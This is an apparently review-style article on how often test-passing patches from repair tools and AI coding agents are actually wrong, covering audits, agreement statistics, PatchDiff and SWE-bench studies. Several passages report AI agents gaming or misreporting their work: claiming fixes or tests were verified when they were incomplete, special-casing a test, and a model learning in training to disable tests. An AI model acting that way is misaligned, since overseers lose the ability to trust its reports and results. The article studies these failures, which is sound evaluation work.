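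Prophet still did far better than you would expect from its search space, because it ranks candidates using human patches, which provide information that the tests don't.

### What a pass is worth

How much confidence a pass deserves therefore depends on the candidates as well as on the tests. Suppose that a share *c* of the candidates is correct. A correct candidate passes the tests with probability *t*, and a wrong one passes with probability *f*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a passing candidate is correct is:

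P(correct | passes) = *ct* / (*ct* + (1 − *c*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of candidates that are correct and pass, and the denominator is the share that pass, whether correct or not. Two made-up cases show how much *c* matters.

Suppose a repair tool searches 10,000 candidate patches, of which only 100 (1%) are correct. If the tests accept every correct patch and 5% of the 9,900 wrong ones, then 100 correct patches and 495 wrong ones pass. Only about 17% of the 595 passing patches are correct.

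Now suppose an agent's patches are correct 60% of the time, and the tests accept 95% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 patches, 570 of the 600 correct ones pass, and so do 80 of the 400 wrong ones. That means 570 of the 650 passing patches are correct, or about 88%. These tests are four times as likely as the previous ones to accept a wrong patch, but a patch that passes is much more likely to be correct because the agent writes correct patches more often.

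The value of *f* also depends on how the patches are generated. Random edits often break a program so badly that any test would fail. A capable agent's mistakes are probably subtler, so the same tests may catch fewer of them.

When none of the candidates is correct, trying more of them raises the chance that a wrong patch passes the tests. If each wrong patch has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 independent candidates passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. GenProg tried up to 400 candidates in a run. With 400 independent candidates, even a 1% chance for each would mean a 98% chance that at least one wrong patch passes. Candidates aren't independent in practice, because a tool or model tends to repeat its mistakes, so these figures are only a rough guide.

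In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models repeatedly attempt short Python exercises from two sets. Each exercise has a few basic tests, and an extended version has many more. A model kept trying until a solution passed the basic tests, and the researchers then used the extended tests to judge whether that solution was correct.

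Retrying until a solution passes the tests can't raise accuracy above the probability that a passing solution is correct, because each new pass is as likely to be wrong as the last. This limit was lower for weaker models, whose passing solutions were wrong more often. Some couldn't have matched the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited retries.

Across a whole set of exercises, the share of passing solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. The models solved the easy exercises within a few tries, so later passes came mostly from hard ones, where a passing solution was more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues calculated that if a wrong solution does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts is five or fewer for each of the four models they plotted, even if attempts were free. The exercises are far smaller than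 a SWE-bench issue, but the ceiling applies to any test that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

### How coding agents overfit to tests

Even when the scoring tests are hidden, an agent can fit its patch to tests it wrote itself. Those tests depend on its reading of the issue, so if the agent has misunderstood what the program should do, the patch and the tests can contain the same mistake.

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured how often a patch passes a generated test and fails the benchmark's tests. They used 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified and two models that are now old, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. For each issue, one existing system wrote a patch and another wrote a test, both using the same model. If the patch failed the generated test, the researchers tried to improve it:

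1. They ran the test on the original code and on the patched code. A good test should fail on the first and pass on the second.
2. If it didn't, they gave the model the test, the relevant functions and the error logs, and asked whether the patch or the test needed changing.
3. The model rewrote whichever it had chosen.
4. They kept the new version if it scored higher on a measure that combined the two test results with the share of changed lines that the test executed.
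5. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping once the test failed on the old code and passed on the new.

Before any rewriting, 229 of Claude's patches passed their generated tests, but 50 of those (22%) failed the benchmark's tests. For GPT-4o, 58 of the 176 patches that passed their generated tests (33%) failed the benchmark's.

The rewriting made 22 more of Claude's patches pass their generated tests, but 14 of the 22 were wrong by the benchmark's tests. For GPT-4o, 13 of 22 were wrong. This brought the overall rates to 25.5% and 35.9%. Rewriting helped a little, with a net gain of five solved issues for Claude. The method doesn't account for all of the high error rate among the rewritten patches, since the first patch had already failed on these issues and they were probably harder, which means a lower *c* in the formula.

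In one of the issues, for example, Django's administration pages displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotation marks instead of double ones. The generated test checked one simple value. The rewritten patch passes that test by converting values to JSON, but it shows the placeholder for an empty field when a value can't be converted. The benchmark's test includes such a value and requires Django to show it in Python's notation.

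When the model fixed a mismatch, it usually changed the patch and left the test unchanged, as in 18 of Claude's 22 successful rewrites. Ahmed and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relied too heavily on the tests.

In another experiment, the model could not see the generated test and was told only whether its patch had passed. With the other hints removed too, 14 of Claude's rewritten patches passed, and eight of those were wrong. So the model could overfit to a test without reading it.

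Finally, they gave the models the benchmark's own fail-to-pass tests. Of the patches that then passed those tests, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke something else that the benchmark checks. These rates are much lower, but they count only regressions, because the researchers had no hidden tests left to detect an incomplete fix.

The researchers used the benchmark's tests to judge correctness throughout, so some of the patches counted as wrong may have failed an unfair test. They also didn't determine whether the patch or the generated test was more to blame in each case. Their procedure was a fixed sequence of steps, while an agent decides when to write tests and what to do with the results.

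In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined what agents do when they can choose whether to write tests, using six models on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for 84% of the issues and solved 74%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them for only 2% and solved 72%. In the five models that wrote enough tests to compare, the files contained more statements that print a value than assertions that check one. When an agent prints a value, its only oracle is its own judgment of whether the value is right.

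Chen and colleagues then told GPT-5.2 to write tests. It did so for nearly every issue and solved 359, as many as before. It solved 27 issues it had previously missed and failed on 27 it had previously solved, though some of this difference could be chance, since the researchers ran each version only once.

Tests written by coding agents may also be easy to pass. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that agents are more likely than other developers to add mocks, which are stand-ins for real parts of a program. A test with a mock can pass even if the real parts don't work together.

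An agent may also stop too soon because it treats passing checks as a sign that the work is finished. The agent that wrote the bad flush patch reported the issue fixed once its checks passed. *SCATE* (2026) describes a similar case in which the agent's whole task was to write thorough tests. Google's Gemini CLI reported that its tests were "generated and verified" when they covered only 31% of the branches in the code. According to the paper, agents tend to test simple methods and straightforward paths even when told to cover as much as possible.

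Occasionally a model goes further and targets the test itself, either by special-casing it, as the triangle patch did, or by switching it off. Ahmed and colleagues cite Baker and others (2025), who found that a model rewarded during training for passing tests could learn to disable them instead of improving the code. Hidden tests give some protection against this, but if the agent can see and edit all of a project's tests, someone has to read its changes to notice.

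## How do people judge whether a test-passing patch is correct?

Researchers usually have people read a test-passing patch to judge whether it is correct. In a correctness audit, people do this for a set of patches and give each one a verdict. The results depend partly on which patches the researchers include, who judges them, and what the judges compare them with.

### An audit of Java patches

Qi and colleagues audited patches for C programs. Martinez, Xuan and colleagues did much the same for Java in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018). They ran three repair tools on 224 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. Each bug comes with the developer patch and at least one test that fails because of the bug. The tools were Nopol, which repairs conditions, and jGenProg and jKali, Java versions of GenProg and the deletion-only Kali. They produced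 84 plausible patches for 47 bugs.

The researchers judged each patch as follows:

1. One of them, the analyst, compared the patch with the developer patch. It counted as correct if the two were identical, or if the analyst thought they would make the program behave the same way.
2. The analyst explained the verdict to a second researcher, the reviewer, in a live session.
3. If either had doubts or they disagreed, they recorded the verdict as "unknown".
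4. They wrote a short explanation and published it.

Judging a patch took from a couple of minutes to several hours, and the whole audit took more than ten working days. The researchers judged 11 patches correct and 61 incorrect, and marked 12 as unknown.

Some patches were easy to judge. One function in a mathematics library was supposed to return an array of random samples, but it could crash while filling the array. jKali deleted the line that filled it. The patched function no longer crashed, but it returned an array of empty values. It passed the test because the test checked only that the array had the right length.

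Others required knowledge of code outside the patch. In one program, if the user paused a stopwatch and then stopped it, the stop overwrote the time saved by the pause. The developers and Nopol both fixed this by adding a condition to the line that records the time:

| Patch | Record the time only if |
|---|---|
| Developers' | `running_state == STATE_RUNNING` |
| Nopol's | `stop_time < STATE_RUNNING` |

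Nopol's condition compares a time with a constant that stands for a state. It looks like nonsense but works because the constant happens to be 1. The program sets `stop_time` to −1 while the stopwatch is running and to a clock time in milliseconds, a huge number, when the user pauses it. The two conditions are therefore true in the same situations, and Martinez and colleagues judged the patch correct.

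The reviewers rated 21 of the 84 patches "hard" or "expert" to assess. "Hard" meant they had to run the program in a debugger, and "expert" meant they lacked the necessary knowledge of the program's subject.

### Which patches to judge, and how to count them

Martinez and colleagues stopped each tool at its first plausible patch, so their audit doesn't show how often continuing the search would have produced a correct one.

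The success rate also depends on what is counted. The 11 correct patches fix nine different bugs, because all three tools fixed one of the bugs. The success rate is 13% of the patches, 19% of the bugs for which the tools had a plausible patch, or 4% of the bugs they attempted.

The choice of tools matters even more. Liu, Bissyandé and colleagues (2020), in *On the Efficiency of Test Suite based Program Repair*, ran 16 Java repair tools on Defects4J, which by then had 395 bugs. They also stopped at the first plausible patch. Across all the tools, their results add up to 143 correct patches out of 641, or 22%. But the rate for individual tools ranged from 3% for Nopol to 77% for ACS, which orders the patches it tries with particular care.

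### When two different patches count as equivalent

A patch that matches the developer patch word for word is easy to label. For the rest, researchers mostly relied on their own sense of whether two patches were "semantically equivalent", meaning that they have the same effect on the program. Liu and colleagues tried to make this standard explicit. They collected patches that the developers of six repair tools had labeled correct, and worked out what kinds of difference those developers had been willing to overlook. They published ten rules in the paper and more online. Here are five of them:

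| Difference | Example |
|---|---|
| Writing out a method | The developers call a function that checks whether a value is in range. The tool inserts the checks directly. |
| Restating a condition | The developers write `x > 0`. The tool writes `x >= 0 and not x == 0`. |
| Returning earlier | The developers add a condition to the final `return`. The tool returns `false` earlier if that condition fails. |
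| Changing an error message | Both patches raise the same kind of error, but with different text. |
| Adding checks | The developers skip an item if either of two strings is missing. The tool skips it in two further cases as well. |

The first three differences needn't affect what the program does. A different error message changes its behavior, but usually not in a way that matters. The extra checks are harmless only if skipping the item in those two cases never changes the result, which the judge has to establish from the surrounding code. So in practice "equivalent" means the patches agree in every respect the judges consider important. Writing the rules down lets other people apply them consistently or object to them.

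The rules describe what tool developers accept, and tool developers can be wrong. The rules are also incomplete, so a correct patch may not fit any of them. Because of this, Liu and colleagues called the remaining patches plausible rather than incorrect, and their 22% figure may be somewhat too low.

### Who judges, and how well they agree

The people who built the repair tools usually judge whether the patches are correct. Martinez and colleagues, for example, wrote all three tools they audited. Tool builders know the subject well, but they have an interest in the result, and different groups sometimes disagree.

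*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) describes a patch that received three different verdicts from four groups of judges. The bug was in a charting library that stores the lowest and highest values of a data series. The library's developers fixed it by clearing these two values when the program copies a series. Three repair tools all produced the same patch, which instead recalculates the values at another point in the code. The first tool's developers labeled this patch correct, the second tool's labeled it overfitting, and the third tool's labeled it unknown. A group of independent programmers also judged it overfitting. Ye and colleagues then discussed it by email with the developers of two of the tools, and they all agreed that it was correct.

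The independent programmers had taken part in a study by Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches that researchers had already labeled. The patches came from eight repair tools. The developers had an average of 3.5 years' experience, and most worked for two large software companies. Le and colleagues divided them into seven groups and gave everyone in a group the same patches, so that each patch would have five judges.

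Each developer saw the generated patch next to the developer patch, with links to the source code, the failing tests and their output. They answered yes, no or "I don't know" to the question "Is the generated patch semantically equivalent to the correct patch?" Each had agreed to spend an hour. If the patches were divided equally among the groups, each developer had just over two minutes per patch.

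All the judges agreed on 118 of the patches (62%). A majority judged 152 patches incorrect and 35 correct. Some of the disagreement was probably due to carelessness. Le and colleagues asked 11 developers who had voted against the majority to look at the patch again, without telling them why. Eight replied, and five of them switched to the majority's answer.

This is how the majority verdicts compare with the researchers' original labels:

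| | Researchers: incorrect | Researchers: correct | Researchers: unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent developers: incorrect** | 133 | 10 | 9 | 152 |
| **Independent developers: correct** | 2 | 33 | 0 | 35 |
| **Total** | 135 | 43 | 9 | 187 |

The two sides agree on 166 of the 187 patches, or 89%. But most of the patches are wrong, so two people who labeled nearly everything "incorrect" without looking would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

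κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share to expect by chance, given how often each side uses each label. For the table above:

1. The observed agreement is 166/187, or 0.888.
2. The independent developers called 81.3% of the patches incorrect, and the researchers called 72.2% incorrect. If the labels were unrelated, both sides would say "incorrect" for 0.813 × 0.722 = 58.7% of the patches.
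3. In the same way, both would say "correct" for 0.187 × 0.230 = 4.3%. The independent majority never chose "unknown", so that label adds nothing.
4. The chance agreement is therefore 0.587 + 0.043 = 0.630.
5. Kappa is (0.888 − 0.630) / (1 − 0.630), or about 0.70.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement. The average kappa between pairs of independent developers was 0.69, about the same as between the researchers and those developers.

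Kappa is hard to compare between audits because it tends to fall when one label is much more common than the other. *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2020), which discusses using kappa when selecting papers for a review, gives an example where two judges agree on 80% of the items and kappa is only 0.375. This would happen if each judge rejected 80% of the items, since they would then agree on 68% by chance. If each had rejected half, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. An audit that reports the full table, as Le and colleagues do, lets readers see how lopsided the labels were.

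Kappa also doesn't measure who is right. In 12 cases one side said "correct" and the other "incorrect", and in ten of those the researchers said "correct". They may have been biased in favor of the tools, but someone with two minutes per patch could also easily reject a correct patch that looks odd, such as the stopwatch patch. The independent majority seems to have been wrong about the charting library patch.

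Hiding where each patch came from can reduce bias. Le and colleagues' judges knew which patch a tool had written because they were comparing it with one labeled as correct. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, later used a blinded review for patches written by AI agents.

Another safeguard is to include some patches already known to be correct, which shows how often the judges reject correct code. Neither Martinez and colleagues nor Le and colleagues did this. Tests of an automatic filter in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) show why such a check is useful. The main dataset had 110 incorrect patches and only 29 correct ones, and the filter rejected none of the correct ones. On 194 developer patches, however, it rejected some, about 8% according to Ye and colleagues. The 29 correct patches had been too few, or too simple,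 to reveal the problem. People who judge patches may also reject correct ones, and an audit made up almost entirely of incorrect patches would not reveal this.

### What a failing input adds

A verdict of "incorrect" is much more convincing if it comes with an input on which the patch fails, because anyone can run the program on that input and see the result. People can then disagree only about whether the input is legitimate and what the program should do with it. Qi and colleagues wrote such a test for each plausible patch they called wrong, but most later audits relied on reading the code.

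Ye and colleagues looked for failing inputs to check other researchers' verdicts. They collected 257 patches that the researchers behind 14 repair tools had labeled correct. Apart from formatting and comments, 160 were identical to the developer patch and 97 were different. Ye and colleagues ran tests generated from the developers' fixed versions, as Yu, Martinez and colleagues had done with Nopol's patches, and 16 of the 97 failed at least one test. They examined these 16 by hand and concluded that ten were wrong. They then sent the failing tests to the researchers who had labeled those ten patches correct, and the researchers agreed in every case that the patch was wrong. Five of the researchers said they had overlooked such inputs or not given them enough thought.

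Two of the ten patches show how easy it is to miss an error by reading. The developers fixed a text-formatting bug by adding one statement inside an `if` block. A repair tool called CapGen added the same statement one line too early in one patch and two lines too early in another, so it ran whether or not the condition was true. Both patches look almost identical to the developer patch, but they make the program run out of memory on ten of the generated inputs.

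Four of the ten overturned verdicts were among the 11 "correct" verdicts in Martinez and colleagues' audit of 84 patches. The disputed patch for the charting library, which they had labeled "unknown", turned out to be correct. These changes reduce the number of correct patches from 11 to eight, and the audit's main finding, that most of the patches were wrong, still holds.

Another three of the ten verdicts came from the developers of ACS and SimFix, two of the six tools from which Liu and colleagues derived their equivalence rules. So the labels behind the rules contained errors, though that doesn't mean any particular rule is wrong.

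Generated tests miss many wrong patches. When Le and colleagues tried two test generators on their patches, the generators together exposed only 51 of the 152 patches that the independent majority considered incorrect. Ye and colleagues got better results, mainly by using a different generator, but still missed 107 of the 381 patches that researchers had labeled as overfitting.

Ye and colleagues also read the 81 patches that differed from the developer patch but passed all the generated tests, and judged two of them wrong. When given a missing value, both raise a different kind of error from the developer patch. This standard is stricter than Liu and colleagues' rule about error messages but does not contradict it, because that rule covers only the text of the message. Ye and colleagues say such cases are hard to judge because researchers have no agreed criteria.

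### When the developer patch is a poor reference

The other six patches that failed Ye and colleagues' tests were correct, even though they behaved differently from the developer patch. The reasons varied:

- One test set an error tolerance to about −1,397. The program compares the tolerance with absolute values, so a negative one makes no sense.
- Two patches raised the right kind of error, but from a different function.
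- One patch calculated the logarithm of a factorial. The developers had also sped up this calculation by adding a table of ready-made answers for small numbers, and for 10 the two results differ in the fifteenth decimal place.
- One patch crashed on an illegal missing value. The developers' version happens to return before it reaches the code that would crash.
- One patch raised an error when it received an invalid number, while the developers' version silently ignored the problem. Ye and colleagues thought that the generated patch was arguably better.

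Comparing a patch with the developer patch is convenient because the judge can work out whether two pieces of code do the same thing without knowing everything the program is supposed to do. Even this comparison can be difficult, and no algorithm can decide it for all programs. The larger problem is that this method treats everything the developers did as a requirement.

Bugs often have more than one reasonable fix, and the fixes may differ on inputs that nobody has specified. A strict comparison with the developers' patch would then reject a valid alternative. If the developers made a mistake, the comparison would reject a patch that avoids it and accept one that repeats it. Martinez and colleagues assumed that all the developer patches in Defects4J were correct. Liu and colleagues also used them as the reference, but acknowledged in a footnote that they might contain errors.

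Developers may also make unrelated changes alongside a fix, such as the table of logarithms. Wang and colleagues found the same problem with coding agents' patches. Two correct patches differed from the developers' only because the developers' patches included irrelevant changes.

A judge can also use the issue text as a reference, asking whether the patch makes the change requested in the issue without breaking anything else. This allows for different solutions, but many issues don't describe what should happen in unusual cases. The issue text and the developer patch therefore work best together. The developer patch helps the judge find differences in behavior, and the issue, the documentation or the rest of the code helps the judge decide whether they matter. Ye and colleagues did something similar when they checked the 16 patches that had failed their tests. They counted a failure against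 a patch only if it was related to the bug and the program was meant to handle the input.

### Why an "uncertain" verdict matters

Some patches remain doubtful after all this, and an audit that allows only "correct" and "incorrect" hides that doubt by reporting a single figure for the share of correct patches. Martinez and colleagues originally judged 11 of 84 patches correct and left 12 as unknown. If their other verdicts are right, the true share of correct patches is between 13% (if all the unknown ones are incorrect) and 27% (if all of them are correct).

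Most patches labeled "unknown" may well be incorrect. In Le and colleagues' study, the original researchers had labeled nine of the patches unknown, and the majority of independent judges called each of the nine incorrect. But one of them was the patch for the charting library, for which "unknown" was a better verdict than a confident "incorrect".

Researchers who reuse these labels often need every patch marked as either correct or incorrect. Xiong and colleagues left the unknown patches out of their dataset because they couldn't use them to score their filter. This probably removes many of the hardest cases, so a tool may do better on such a dataset than it would in practice. The effect could be large for coding agents. Wang and colleagues examined 77 agent patches that behaved differently from the developers' patches and could not decide whether 51 of them were correct.

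## How often is an AI agent's test-passing patch wrong when compared with the developer's fix?

In 2024, SWE-agent running on GPT-4 was the best open-source agent on the SWE-bench leaderboard, with 286 of the 2,294 issues officially solved. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) used its logs to identify 251 patches that had definitely passed every test, and compared them with the developer patches. Three people judged each patch independently and then discussed their disagreements.

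The original study attributed 78 of the 251 passes (31%) to weak tests. Aleithan (2025) later relabeled the same patches for a master's thesis and attributed 62 (25%) to weak tests. The figures below come from the thesis because it is more recent. Of the 62 patches, Aleithan classed 33 as incomplete and 19 as incorrect. The other ten changed different files or functions than the developers' patches did.

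Even the 25% figure is rough, because the judges relied heavily on how closely a patch resembled the developers'. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 correct patches, 45 of which had different code from the developers' patches, and some of those 45 changed different places in the code.

At least one patch in the "incorrect" group also looks correct. The issue asked for a way to go through Django's ordered sets backwards. Django stores the elements of such a set as the keys of a dictionary. The developers' patch reverses the dictionary, and the agent's patch reverses the dictionary's keys. According to the thesis, these give entirely different results. But in Python, reversing a dictionary gives you its keys in reverse order:

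```python
d = {"a": 1, "b": 2}
list(reversed(d))         # ['b', 'a']
list(reversed(d.keys()))  # ['b', 'a']
```

Running both versions on one small input would have shown that they agree.

### Running all of the developers' tests

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) relied much more on running the patches. They collected all 877 plausible patches that three agents had submitted for the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified: 311 from CodeStory, 301 from LearnByInteract and 265 from OpenHands.

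They started by running all of each project's test files, including those that SWE-bench leaves out, once with the agent's patch and once with the developers'. They counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the developers' patch passed. They repeated each such test 20 times on the developers' version to guard against flaky tests, whose results can change from run to run. They also ignored tests of coding style, such as checks for spaces at the ends of lines.

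Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed. One was CodeStory's patch for an issue about how Django stores session data, the information a website keeps about a visitor between page loads. The patch was supposed to write the data in an older format when a certain setting was on, but Django's existing function for reading that format apparently couldn't read the result. The developers already had a test that caught this, but it was in a file the benchmark doesn't run.

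Excluding the 68 patches lowers the agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. This part of the problem takes little work to fix, since the tests already exist.

### How PatchDiff looks for differences

To find wrong patches that pass even the full set of developer tests, Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff. It tries to write a differentiating test, which passes under one of two patches and fails under the other. It works like this:

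1. **Skip identical patches.** If the agent's patch matches the developers' apart from comments, there is nothing to test.
2. **Find functions to test.** PatchDiff runs the existing tests and records the chain of function calls from each test to the code that either patch changed. The first function in the chain that isn't part of the tests becomes a target. The developers test this function directly, so they probably have definite expectations about what it does. PatchDiff uses at most ten targets and prefers those with the shortest chains.
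3. **Collect the relevant code.** It takes the functions that appear in those chains, along with the classes they belong to, and leaves out the rest of the project.
4. **Ask a language model for tests.** The model, GPT-4o mini, gets both patches, the target function, the collected code and examples of the call chains. It has to compare the patches first and then write a test that tells them apart. PatchDiff asks for ten attempts per target.
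5. **Repair broken tests.** If an attempt doesn't separate the patches and some of its tests fail under both, the model gets up to two chances to make them pass on the developers' version. This deals with coding mistakes and wrong expected values.
6. **Filter the results.** PatchDiff drops tests that reach the changed code through some function other than a target. It runs each remaining test 20 times under both patches, and keeps it only if it passes every time under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

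The last rule doesn't exclude every flaky test. A test that fails at random one time in 20, whichever patch is in place, would meet it nearly half the time. But when Wang and colleagues later examined a sample of the results by hand, they didn't report any caused by flaky tests.

PatchDiff works well on the SymPy patch that skipped the check for imaginary coordinates when automatic simplification was off. Wang and colleagues had to look up two other SymPy functions and work out why the original check had failed before they could see the mistake by reading. PatchDiff's test switches simplification off and tries to create a point with imaginary coordinates. The developers' version correctly raises an error, but the agent's version creates the point.

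Here are the results for all three agents:

| Agent | Plausible patches | Fail a developer test | Differ from the developer patch (PatchDiff) | Differ, but pass all developer tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 91 | 74 |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 | 97 | 81 |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 72 | 60 |
| **Total** | **877** | **68** | **260** | **215** |

PatchDiff found that 260 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the developers' fixes, and the developers' tests had missed 215 of these. The differences aren't spread evenly among the agents. Dropping every patch that behaves differently shrinks LearnByInteract's benchmark lead over OpenHands from 7.2 points to 2.2.

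Wang and colleagues also tried two existing test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on the 133 patches whose projects used a recent enough version of Python. Neither found a difference for any patch, while PatchDiff found one for 56. This was partly because Pynguin and CoverUp had trouble running on real projects. Pynguin generated tests for only three patches and CoverUp for 40.

### How the patches differed

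To see which differences were mistakes, Wang and colleagues read a sample of 77 of the 260 patches. They first sorted the patches by what had caused the difference:

| Compared with the developer patch, the agent's patch | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| makes the same change in a different way | 36 (47%) | Adds a comma to a tuple only if the tuple isn't empty, while the developers always add it |
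| makes an extra change | 21 (27%) | Adds special treatment of zero to a function that checks vectors |
| has no change in common with it | 16 (21%) | Alters a Django class, while the developers altered the condition for reporting an error |
| leaves out a change | 4 (5%) | Prevents an unwanted warning in one Matplotlib function but not in another |

The agents made extra changes much more often than they left something out. In 13 of the 21 patches with an extra change, the agent added code for situations the developers hadn't dealt with, such as unusual inputs. Such code can make a program sturdier, but it can also introduce bugs.

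In the comma example, the part of SymPy that turns mathematical expressions into Python code was omitting the comma that Python requires in a one-element tuple, such as `(1,)`. The developers fixed this by putting a comma before every closing parenthesis, but that turns an empty tuple into `(,)`, which isn't valid Python. The agent's patch avoids this, so it seems to handle empty tuples correctly where the developers' fix does not.

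### Wrong, correct and uncertain

One researcher then judged whether each of the 77 patches was correct and discussed the ambiguous ones with another. A patch counted as correct if it did what the issue asked without introducing errors. They judged 22 patches wrong and four correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

The 22 wrong patches had several kinds of fault:

- **Regressions (11).** The SymPy point patch is one of these.
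- **Partial fixes (6).** In scikit-learn, a clustering function crashed if the user set one of its options to a fraction between 0 and 1. LearnByInteract's patch works for some fractions, but others still cause an error.
- **Irrelevant changes (3).** One patch fixes a Django bug but also repeats a nearby line, which adds duplicate entries to a list.
- **Plain coding errors (2).** One patch tries to catch a type of error that it never defined. The tests didn't notice because none of them ran that line.

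Half of the 22 would have failed the developers' full set of tests. Faulty extra changes were responsible for eight.

PatchDiff flagged two of the four correct patches because the developers had made unrelated changes, and the other two because it used inputs the program was never meant to handle.

Most of the 51 uncertain patches differ from the developers' on a point that the issue doesn't cover. For example, a user of the plotting library Matplotlib couldn't save a figure to a file because Python couldn't save the figure's canvas, the object it is drawn on. CodeStory's patch leaves the canvas out of the file, so the figure has no canvas when the user loads it again. With the developers' patch, the canvas is still available after loading. The user had asked only for saving to work, and neither the issue nor the project specifies whether the canvas must be available after loading.

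This kind of uncertainty also arises outside PatchDiff. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) uses 55 Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests but fail stronger ones. For 32 of the 55, the issue may not require the behavior that the failing test checks.

### Estimating how many patches were wrong

The most quoted result of the study is that about 11% of the plausible patches were wrong. Wang and colleagues didn't judge all 877, so they had to extrapolate:

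1. In the sample, 22 of 77 patches were wrong, or 28.6%. If the same is true of all 260 patches that PatchDiff flagged, about 74 of them are wrong.
2. Another 23 patches failed the developers' tests although PatchDiff had found no difference. That makes 97.
3. 97 out of 877 is 11%.

Each agent attempted 500 issues, so 97 wrong patches across three agents would inflate their scores by an average of about 6.5 percentage points. The paper gives 6.4 in its main text, which fits the data better than the 6.2 in its abstract.

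The 11% counts every uncertain patch as correct. This makes a large difference, since two thirds of the sample was uncertain:

| Uncertain patches that are really wrong | Estimated number of wrong patches | Share of all 877 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 11% |
| Half | 183 | 21% |
| All | 269 | 31% |

So 11% is best read as the low end of a range that goes up to 31%. The small sample matters less than the uncertain patches do. Wang and colleagues give a margin of error of about nine points on the 28.6%, which would move the 11% by just under three points. Wu and colleagues report only the raw counts, without extrapolating. For comparison, Yu, Cao and colleagues found that strengthened tests reject about a fifth of the passing patches from a later group of agents.

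Both ends of the range may be too low, because they leave out wrong patches that neither the developers' tests nor PatchDiff caught. The 68 patches that failed a developer test allow a rough estimate of how many there are. PatchDiff flagged only 45 of these, so it missed a third. In the sample, 11 of the 66 patches that passed all the developers' tests were wrong. At that rate, about 36 of the 215 flagged patches that passed those tests would be wrong. If PatchDiff also missed a third of the wrong patches that passed the tests, there would be about 54 in all. Adding the 68 gives 122, or 14% of the plausible patches, even with every uncertain patch counted as correct.

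This correction assumes that PatchDiff is equally good at catching both kinds of wrong patch. It may well be worse at catching those that passed the developers' tests, in which case the figure would be higher still. PatchDiff also used a small, cheap language model, and a stronger one would probably find more differences.

### Bugs inside Google

SWE-bench consists of public Python projects, which may have been in the models' training data. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (Rondon, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used 178 bugs from Google's own code, all of which Google's developers had fixed in the summer of 2024. People had reported 78 of them, and automatic tools the other 100.

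Half of the machine-reported bugs came from sanitizers, tools that check a running program for errors such as reading memory it shouldn't. The other half were order-dependent tests, which pass or fail depending on which tests ran before them, usually because one test leaves something behind that another needs.

Rondon and colleagues built a simple agent called Passerine, which could search the code, read and edit files, and run tests. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, and they ran it 20 times on each bug. They called a plausible patch valid if it also behaved the same as the developers' fix. One researcher judged the patches and consulted two others about the difficult ones.

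| Source of the bug report | Bugs | With a plausible patch | With a valid patch | Plausible patches but no valid one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers | 50 | 39 (78%) | 31 (62%) | 8 of 39 (21%) |
| Order-dependent tests | 50 | 34 (68%) | 12 (24%) | 22 of 34 (65%) |
| All machine reports | 100 | 73 (73%) | 43 (43%) | 30 of 73 (41%) |
| People | 78 | 20 (25.6%) | 14 (17.9%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

Patches for order-dependent tests did worst because the tests were run only in the one order known to fail. A patch could pass by making that order work without removing the underlying dependence. Rondon and colleagues suggest trying other orders as well.

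For bugs that people had reported, the researchers describe the gap between plausible and valid patches as small, and credit the developers' tests, which the agent couldn't see. The gap is small in percentage points partly because the agent found so few plausible patches for these bugs. Of the 20 bugs for which it did find one, 30% had no valid patch. That is a higher share than for the sanitizer bugs, but 20 bugs are too few for the comparison to mean much.

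These figures count bugs, not patches, so they can't be compared directly with Wang and colleagues' 11%. If one of the 20 runs produced a valid patch and ten others produced plausible but wrong ones, the bug still counts as a success. A developer who picked a plausible patch at random might therefore get a wrong one more often than the table suggests. But Rondon and colleagues may also have rejected some good alternatives, since they required equivalence and had no "uncertain" category.

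### Compiler bugs

The rate can be much higher for difficult software. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on bugs in LLVM, which many programming languages use to turn source code into instructions a processor can run. Some of the bugs make LLVM crash, while others make it silently produce a program that does the wrong thing.

The study tested two agents and five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, on 229 recent LLVM bugs. A patch passed if the patched LLVM handled the example that had triggered the bug and still passed its regression tests, typically more than 700 per bug. An active LLVM developer and maintainer then reviewed every passing patch to decide whether it was sound enough to be worth other developers' time.

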